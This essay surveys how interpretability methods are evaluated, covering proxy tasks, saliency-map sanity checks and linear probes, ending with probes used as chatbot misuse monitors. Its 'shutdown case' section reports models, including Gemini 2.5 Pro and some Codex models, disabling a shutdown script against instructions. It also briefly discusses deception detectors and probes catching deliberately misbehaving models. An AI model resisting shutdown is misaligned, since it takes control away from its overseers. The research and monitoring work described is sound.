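*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), an early attempt by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, sets out three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, people use the explanation to do the real task, such as making a medical diagnosis. At the middle level, people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output. The least demanding level involves no people and uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

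Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that evaluation without human subjects, which scores a stand-in for explanation quality, fits best once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. They thought it may also be appropriate when a method is not yet mature. This allowance is weak because often nobody has checked the stand-in for an immature method, so a good score justifies further work but hardly justifies trusting the method. Their levels of evaluation also measure mainly what an explanation does for people. An explanation could help doctors while misdescribing the network, so even the most demanding level does not replace a test of faithfulness.

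Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed judging each interpretability method on a particular task. They compared the methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of a patient's health. They therefore regarded existing methods as only potential diagnostics, which researchers still had to test on well-defined uses.

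In an example from Chen and colleagues, a data scientist wants to debug a model that finds objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague to test, so the researchers and the data scientist narrow it to the question of whether the model recognises a tennis racket by the racket itself or by the person who usually holds it. Before choosing an interpretability method, they should show that conventional checks can't easily answer this question. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of people making decisions with AI help, in which showing the model's confidence compared well with dedicated explanations.

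Under this proposal, a method gets no credit for a use that nobody has defined. A single failure also counts less against a method, just as failing to detect an irregular heartbeat doesn't make an X-ray a worse tool. But the proposal starts from a user with a problem, so it offers little guidance on a method whose best use nobody has found yet.

### Proxy tasks and the two-week check

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, leaves more room for exploration. It pairs each proxy task with a "North Star", the larger goal the task is supposed to track. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal. The team adopted this rule partly because its own work on sparse autoencoders had improved internal measures without showing much about what the method was useful for.

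Researchers on a focused project choose the goal and the task first, while those on an exploratory project follow their curiosity and look for a task afterwards. Two researchers whom the team supervised, for instance, compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing before it answers, with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions for each next word differed. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well.

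The researchers guessed that the base model can backtrack but doesn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose this test after forming their hypothesis, which the team allows. This left them some freedom to pick a test that favored the hypothesis, but the hybrid could still have failed, so its success is some evidence that the hypothesis is right.

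The team also asks for some evidence that goes beyond interpretability's own terms. If a researcher thinks that neuron 3 detects drooping ears, correctly predicting that the network will misclassify a set of huskies is stronger support than a second picture of a drooping ear.

For exploratory work, the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, asking every few days what the main idea is, and talking to someone outside the project when the time runs out. Researchers who still have no proxy task by then may set one more time limit, but shouldn't keep extending it. Internally, the team aims to see within two weeks whether a direction looks promising, and allows longer when experiments are slower.

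The two-week limit is the time limit that Feyerabend found missing in Lakatos. It is arbitrary, as he would have predicted, but it does less harm because it applies to one project instead of a whole line of research. Two weeks without a result is a reason to try another approach to the problem, but it is only weak evidence that the family of methods is a dead end. Many such failures on different problems would be stronger evidence.

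The essay itself describes a team that works differently, Jack Lindsey's group of five at Anthropic, which finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to this character. They needed that direction before they could ask something testable, such as whether holding that activity high would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. The Google DeepMind team thinks starting with a proxy task might have failed on this project.

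It attributes the group's success to unusually good research judgement and early access to new models, where there is much to discover, and says most readers probably lack these advantages. That may be right, but research judgement is easiest to recognise after it has produced results, so a newcomer can't use this exception to decide whether to continue into a third week.

### Simple methods first: the shutdown case

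The team's main example of starting with simple methods is an experiment in which a model solves maths problems on a computer and runs a command to fetch each new one. The experimenters warn the model that if it fetches the next problem, they will shut it down before it finishes the set. Models sometimes disable the shutdown script, which is stored on the same computer, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

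The researchers wanted to know whether this behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was real misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing aims its developers did not intend, or had a harmless explanation. Analysing the model's internals would have taken substantial resources, so they first read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Gemini seemed to be confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

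The explanation came from a method that takes little effort, and it then passed a test that it could have failed. The team concluded that rigour comes from trying to refute hypotheses and combining several kinds of evidence. It no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous. But the test does not rule out every rival explanation, because a model with a weak preference for staying on that gave way to a firm order would have behaved the same way. The finding may also not extend to other models. In follow-up work, Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The team got a useful answer without analysing Gemini's internals, but the case can't show that analysing them would have added nothing, because nobody tried.

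### When the proxy becomes the target

Proxy tasks have a known weakness, which the team discusses as Goodhart's law. For example, researchers who want to detect strategic deception might build a lie detector that only picks up explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If their test set consists of such admissions, the detector will score very well and still miss the deception they care about.

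The team replies that researchers shouldn't maximise performance on a proxy task blindly. They should keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without serving the larger goal, try the method on different data, and replace the task when success on it no longer indicates progress towards that goal. Testing the faulty lie detector on a lie without an admission would reveal its flaw. This approach works less well when nobody has thought of the relevant difference between the task and the goal, because it depends on the same human judgement that proxy tasks were meant to check. Having outsiders design the new test cases would help.

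*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection to the pragmatic approach. It argues that interpretability methods carry extra burdens that methods working from outside the model avoid, yet the pragmatic approach compares the two on the same results. Work therefore survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. The essay expresses doubt that anyone can keep one score for understanding and another for the metric, since "the metric one eats the other", and concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

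The Google DeepMind team makes some allowance for this. It considers comparison with baselines crucial for a project that contributes a method, but a project that contributes an understanding of some behaviour mainly needs predictions that hold up. The hybrid of base and reasoning model is the second kind of project, so its makers did not have to prove that their way of comparing models was the best available. But the team also thinks that most contributions relevant to safety are really about methods, because today's models differ so much from future ones. In practice, much of the work would still have to be compared with baselines, so the critic's worry remains reasonable for research that needs several years before it can beat them.

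### Two proposals from May 2026

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging findings by whether they are actionable, meaning that they lead people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. It grades work by how precisely the researchers specify that action and how well they have tested it. Its checklist asks researchers to define the problem, identify who could act on the answer, propose the action, carry it out where possible, and use realistic models and data. They should then check whether the result beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), holds in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and gives its audience an explanation they can use.

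Few researchers meet all of these criteria, and some fall short even when they try. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

The paper doesn't require every project to be actionable immediately. It describes a 2021 study by Mor Geva, one of its authors, and colleagues, who interpreted certain layers of language models as a memory that looks up stored values by their keys. The study recommended no specific action, so it gets low grades for precision and testing, yet it helped inspire later methods for editing what a model has learned. The checklist could not have distinguished the study, when it first appeared, from one that led nowhere. The grades become more informative over time, because a promising line of work should move from vague suggestions to specific, tested actions. This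 resembles Laudan's interest in the rate of progress.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* starts from scientific claims instead of decisions. It links each of its three criteria to a use. To repair a known fault, engineers need falsifiable claims about its cause. To find hidden faults behind plausible outputs, they need reproducible results that hold when the data changes. To anticipate faults nobody has seen, they need predictions.

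The paper illustrates this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine form could then represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which might not. Both readings fit all the training data, and ablating the neuron would give the same result under either. They predict different translations of a sentence that identifies the doctor as a woman, so a researcher has to test the neuron on sentences unlike those in training.

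*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a related distinction between explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs and those that also match its intermediate steps. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different procedures, so a description of one would pass every test of the other's outputs but be wrong about how the other works. The paper also makes falsifiability part of its definition of mechanistic interpretability.

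*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates four families of methods as follows:

| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention-based explanations | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must base their predictions on concepts that experts have chosen and labelled, which makes their reasoning easy to check and correct. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions improved significantly after experts intervened on the model. But the chosen concepts often don't carry over to other tasks, or even to other datasets.

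The ratings are the authors' judgement, and the paper supports them unevenly, with a long discussion of the problems of sparse autoencoders but hardly any argument about probing. A rating for a whole family of methods also hides large differences, because researchers can use a probe to make a sharp prediction or no prediction at all. The table is best read as a summary of how people typically used these methods by 2026. It can't identify dead ends, since a "no" may mark a fault that researchers will fix. The knee study also shows that a method can be useful without meeting all three criteria.

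### Six questions for the cases

We chose the following six questions from the proposals above. We answer them for each of the seven case studies as far as the evidence allows, and sometimes the answer is that nobody has tried. How much each answer matters depends on whether you are deciding to pursue the method, believe its results or rely on it.

1. Does the method report nothing on a null model? An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, but a search through 1,000 of its neurons will probably turn up a few that happen to respond more to dogs than to cats. Researchers should therefore compare the best neuron in the trained network with the best one in the untrained copy. If the two look equally convincing, the method's other successes need a second look.

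2. Has it made a risky prediction that held? A prediction is risky if a well-informed person who had not used the method would have expected something else. "The network will make some mistakes on dogs" is safe. "It will miss most huskies but recognise most spaniels" is risky, unless someone has already noticed that the training photographs contain no huskies.

3. Does it recover known answers? Researchers can plant a mechanism or a flaw in a model and ask others, who don't know what it is, to find it. Success shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on flaws that arise in ordinary training.

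4. Do its results improve under stricter tests? Early results usually come from small models, chosen examples and weak controls. In a promising line of work, researchers add controls and harder cases, and their revised methods do better on them over time. It is a bad sign if the effect shrinks with every control that someone adds.

5. Does it beat a baseline, or find what baselines missed? The two halves suit different methods. A tool for a defined task should outperform prompting, fine-tuning or a linear probe at a comparable cost. A method for exploration may instead reveal something that nobody had thought to look for, but researchers then need to confirm the discovery by other means and check that a simpler search would not have found it.

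6. When it fails, is the failure explained and repaired without lowering the claim? Suppose that a supposed dog neuron stays silent on huskies. If its discoverer now says that it detects "some dogs", the claim has shrunk to fit the failure. If the discoverer says that it detects drooping ears, the new claim explains the failure and makes a fresh prediction, namely that the neuron will also respond to lop-eared rabbits.

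## Saliency maps: convincing pictures that failed control tests

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered to a network's answer. For a photograph labelled "dog", it might be bright over the snout and ears and dark over the lawn. Zach Furman listed saliency maps among the methods researchers had used to mislead themselves. The evidence supports him more for some kinds of map than for others, because two well-known versions passed control tests that two closely related versions failed.

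### From a score back to the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is obvious. In a linear model, the dog score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but for very small changes to one particular photograph it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, then plays the part of the weight. With S for the dog score and xᵢ for the value of pixel i, the brightness of the map at that pixel is

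Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

If raising a pixel on the dog's ear by 0.01 lifts the score from 1.9 to 1.93, and the same change to a pixel in the grass lifts it only to 1.901, the gradients are 3 and 0.1. The map therefore shows the ear pixel thirty times as bright as the grass pixel. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass, starting at the score and working back through the layers, multiplying by the weights at each one.

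*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a variant called guided backpropagation. Neuron 3 in the small network described earlier feeds the dog score through a weight of 2 and receives its input through weights of 1 and −0.5. Ordinary backpropagation therefore passes 2 to the first neuron below it and −1 to the second. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with zero before going further down. It does the same with negative values at every layer, so it keeps only the signals that stay positive all the way to the pixels.

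*Grad-CAM* (2016) traces gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records where in the photograph one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the dog score over each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. If the grid for drooping ears has an average gradient of 0.8 and the grid for wheels has −0.3, places with ears count towards the dog map and places with wheels count against it. The resulting map is a blurry patch, so Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

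Other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient over a series of pictures that fade in from black to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's average by its value in the photograph.

### Early judgements by eye

Researchers often chose between these methods by how their maps looked. Guided backpropagation produces more attractive maps than the plain gradient, but nobody had shown that its maps were more accurate.

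In one exception, Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, though the winner had trained on the objects' locations and they had not. The task had known answers, but it tested whether the bright pixels lay on the object rather than whether the network had used them. If a network recognises dogs by the grass around them, a faithful map should highlight the grass and would lose points for doing so.

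*Grad-CAM* reported studies in which its maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. A shorter 2016 paper on the same work, also titled *Grad-CAM*, reported that guided Grad-CAM helped users do this even when both networks made identical predictions.

### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones and made the maps again. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. They worked down from the output layer, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, a large network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the work on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits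 and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient map and the Grad-CAM map changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed no change, even with every weight random.

Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. After several steps of randomization, the bird in the test photograph was still visible in their maps. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A rank correlation that included the signs fell to zero, while one that ignored them stayed high. The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. On a standard index of visual similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

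For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on the result. The network could only memorise the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training pictures but doing no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer, although the network had never learned what a 0 was. Adebayo and colleagues compared the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same after this cannot show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

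*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a later review, counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

### Why the failed maps looked right

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a network with a single layer, which slides one small filter over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neurons around it are active. The same neurons are active everywhere across an even patch of sky, so the gradient is constant and the map is flat. The pattern of active neurons changes at the outline of a dog, and so does the gradient. This happens whether the filter weights are random or trained. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that something similar happens in deep networks.

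Multiplying the gradient by the input adds a second cause. The background pixels in the digit images are zero, so their product with the gradient is also zero, and the map can highlight only the digit. Even if the gradient were pure noise, the map of a 0 would still show a well-formed 0.

The dog's outline is also where people expect the important pixels to be, so a viewer who sees it in the map takes it as confirmation that the network has learned about dogs.

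### Does the choice of pictures decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test was unfair to guided backpropagation. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and a trained network should too, so similar maps from the two networks might both be correct.

They built tasks in which the trained network had to attend to something different. In one, they pasted together two small photographs from different groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves of the picture with the random network. With the trained network, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso.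 In another task, the images contained a digit and an added shape, and the maps showed whichever one the network had been trained to recognise.

This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. But the evidence is more limited than the original study's, because it consists of example maps from two methods that readers have to judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. The objection also doesn't help an engineer who has an ordinary photograph with one centred dog. If the map would look the same for an untrained network, she can't use it to find out what her own network has learned, even if the map happens to be correct.

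Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods, since both methods passed it on their tasks.

### Removing the "important" pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set a harder test, in which they deleted the pixels a map marked as important and trained a new network on the damaged photographs. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the new network should classify the photographs less accurately. Earlier researchers had deleted pixels and rerun the same network, but a network can fail on such photographs simply because it has never seen any with holes. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop had come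 from the unfamiliar holes.

They therefore trained five new networks from scratch for each method and level of deletion. Before training, they replaced the pixels that the method ranked most important in every training and test image with the average colour. They did this on three collections of photographs. The table gives their results on ImageNet, the largest of the three, with 90% of the pixels replaced. Lower accuracy means that the method had found pixels the networks needed.

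| Method of choosing the pixels to delete | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

The plain gradient had passed both randomisation tests but did worse than chance here, so a map can depend on the weights and still identify poorly which pixels carry the information.

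The last two methods make 15 noisy copies of the photograph and compute the gradient for each. One averages the squares of the results and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why this works so well. Part of the reason is that squaring removes the sign, so strong evidence against a label also counts as important. Squaring alone raised the basic methods slightly above chance. The original 2013 gradient method also ignored the sign, so the table somewhat understates its performance.

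The test is biased towards methods that mark compact areas. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new network can fill in scattered holes but not a whole missing object. The two winning methods tended to delete whole objects. Grad-CAM, which marks blurry patches, was among the best methods when *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small pictures. The 2021 paper suggested that smoothness was helping. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its score to Grad-CAM's level.

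### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. A scan covers thousands of spots, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 spots will produce about 500 false alarms. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for testing so many spots.

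Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem extends well beyond saliency maps. They collect reports that probing, circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction (which matches a network's parts to the steps of a proposed algorithm) have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They also showed that a classifier trained on the activations of a random language model could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

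The analogy is imperfect because a random network, unlike a dead salmon, still passes on information about its input. The words of a review reveal a good deal about its tone, and random layers preserve some of that information. The classifier has therefore found real information that the network did not learn. Méloux and colleagues make this point themselves about a similar experiment on parts of speech.

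Their remedy for false findings is a general version of the Adebayo test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and counts how many random versions score at least as well. The p-value, roughly the chance of so good a score if training had added nothing, is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions that all score lower, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% limit. Méloux and colleagues tried this with 100 random versions of BERT, an older language model. Classifiers on every layer of the trained model beat guessing at the tone of film reviews by a wide margin, but on no layer could the test distinguish them from classifiers on the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a test of whether a model encodes the location of places, the trained model's final layers did beat the random versions,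 though much of the geography was already present in the representations of the words that went in. (Researchers who work with probes have their own version of this check, called control tasks.)

Méloux and colleagues think that comparison with random networks is a very weak test, and that a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. In their smallest example, parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. The network still works when B is removed, so A looks like the whole mechanism, but B looks like the whole mechanism when A is removed instead. More data of this kind will never resolve the conflict. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which would not happen if B were the whole mechanism. Forcing B on rules out the A-only explanation in the same way.

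They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions it is meant to answer, report its uncertainty, test it against stated alternatives, and list all the remaining explanations if the evidence can't single one out. This applies to practical benchmarks too, since a good score on a useful task can also be a false positive. The advice is sound whether or not their diagnosis is correct. They trace most of the field's failures to this single cause, but guided backpropagation failed for a more specific reason, involving edges and discarded negative signals.

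### Attribution in current use

Saliency maps are still used despite these results. *Position* reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. They named 16 techniques. Across all kinds of explanation, the most common goals were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug models. Just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. To check the results, 38.2% used some kind of sanity check, while 23.5% did not check faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that many users still don't run tests like those of 2018.

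Some developers of new methods now routinely run the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, finds that they change when the weights are random, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This inference is too strong, because the plain gradient passed the same test and then did worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, more accurately describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

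### Was the test too harsh for a young method?

The weight test checked only whether an explanation of a network depended on that network. It was fair to apply this test to guided backpropagation in 2018, even though the method was only four years old, because maps could pass without being useful or better than those from other methods.

The random-network test was also easy to run. Every engineer has a random network before training starts, and a saliency map takes one backward pass, so Springenberg and colleagues could have run the test in an afternoon in 2014. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about newer methods, for which several null models take no more compute than one run of the network. The label test takes more compute because it requires training a second network. Hooker and colleagues' test requires training a great many networks, so it's reasonable not to require it of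 a new method at first.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test, so it did not condemn saliency methods as a whole. It distinguished between methods that people had been choosing by taste. Adebayo and colleagues hoped it would lead to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Others read too much into one failure, and Yona and Greenfeld were right to correct that.

Leniency makes more sense before researchers make any claim, and Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. Researchers don't need a null model for a map they use only to decide what to test next, but they do need one if they publish the map as the explanation.

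### The six questions

1. Results on null models differ by method. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights or labels were random, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed on ordinary pictures.

2. Most maps made no risky prediction, because nobody said in advance what the network would do if the map was right. Hooker and colleagues supplied such a prediction. It failed for the three basic methods and held for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

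3. Both methods that Yona and Greenfeld tried recovered the known answer in the examples they showed. They did not report how often the maps were wrong, so this is encouraging but weak.

4. Under stricter tests the family did improve, though mostly through new variants. Guided backpropagation, which made some of the most attractive pictures, came last of the methods in the table.

5. The basic methods lost to random choice and to an edge detector, the two simplest baselines available. Grad-CAM has better evidence, from its studies with users and from the tests on small pictures, but part of its advantage may come from blur.

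6. Researchers explained the failure of guided backpropagation well, but they did not repair it. Its defenders can now claim only that the maps are informative on certain tasks, which is less than an explanation of the network's decision. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did repair the gradient's poor ranking of pixels without lowering the claim, although nobody had predicted that they would.

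## Linear probes: a doubted method that became a working tool

Researchers use a linear probe to look for information inside a network, rather than to mark parts of the input as a saliency map does. They run labelled examples through a trained network, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations, leaving the network unchanged. In 2019 critics showed that a probe can score well for the wrong reason. By early 2026 Google and Anthropic were using probes to monitor their chatbots for misuse, which requires much less of a probe than early researchers had claimed it could do.

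### A weighted sum of activations

Write h for the list of activations. Like a neuron, the probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b, but it then turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the last layer of the small image network has three neurons, with activations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 for one photograph. A probe for "taken outdoors" has learned the weights 2, −1 and 0.4, and the constant −0.9. The total is 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.62. Nobody trained the network to recognise outdoor scenes, so if the probe is right about most new photographs, the activations evidently carry information about the setting.

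Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who helped introduce the method in 2016, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Unlike a thermometer, though, a probe learns. If the activations only preserve which word the network has just read, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, and its score will be weak evidence that the network represents any grammar. Even if the network represents which words are nouns, it may not use that information.

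### Random labels as a control

The first of these worries led to a simple test, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried on ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

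selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger of the two networks adds 0.1 points on grammar and 21.6 points on nonsense. The larger network's 97.3% on grammar is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so much nonsense might have learned the grammar by itself.

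Hewitt and Liang set no threshold for an acceptable probe, but linear probes did best without special tuning. Small neural networks did acceptably once the researchers cut them to ten hidden neurons, penalised large weights, or trained them on fewer sentences. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time but did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, a small neural network scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones. But even after tuning, the most accurate probes on that task were neural networks, so a researcher who uses only simple probes will miss some information about syntax.

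The control also helped Hewitt and Liang interpret results from a null model, a version of ELMo whose layers for combining words in context had never been trained. A linear probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly using the untrained version, against 96.6% using ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training had taught the layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

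Other researchers accepted the need for a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is trivial and unlike language because it gives each word a single label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, partly because selectivity depends on how the researcher tunes the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. A random label depends only on the word, so activations that preserve the word's identity make the control task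 easier for any probe. Low selectivity can therefore result from the activations as well as the probe.

The idea outlasted these objections because researchers could adapt it to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state will work when transplanted. Because states from early in a chain of reasoning work more often than later ones, a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

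### Removing the information

Selectivity doesn't address the second worry, that the network might not use what the probe finds. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the information from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and checked whether its behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

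A probe could read coarse parts of speech (such as noun and verb) from BERT's last layer with 92.3% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions left it at 89.7%. A probe could also tell where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in an earlier layer. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

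The removal method was too crude for some of these results. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that in two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones. The method had deleted hundreds of the 768 directions in BERT's activations. The researchers then tried a more precise technique that removes one direction for each label. Deleting coarse parts of speech this way took 12 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while deleting 12 random directions changed almost nothing.

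The drop shrank from 32 points to 7, but the contrast with the random control was now much clearer. BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words, though less than the first experiment suggested. These methods are only guaranteed to remove information that a linear probe can read, so BERT's true dependence on parts of speech could be larger.

### A detector has less to prove

Suppose a company wants to know whether a user is asking its chatbot for help with a cyberattack. It can have experts label a few thousand prompts and train a probe on the chatbot's activations. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, it is good enough for this purpose, even if the chatbot never uses the information the probe reads. The company can check the probe directly against the experts' labels, but it can't check a claim about how the network works that way.

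In one early experiment of this kind, Anthropic researchers used probes to detect when models they had trained to misbehave were about to do so. (A later section covers tests with planted flaws.) Cost was a strong reason to take the idea further. The usual way to monitor a chatbot is to have a second language model read the conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the added cost of this at about 25% for one pair of Claude models. A probe uses activations that the chatbot computes anyway. In their tests, one linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the chatbot's size, at almost no extra cost.

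In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads every layer of an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

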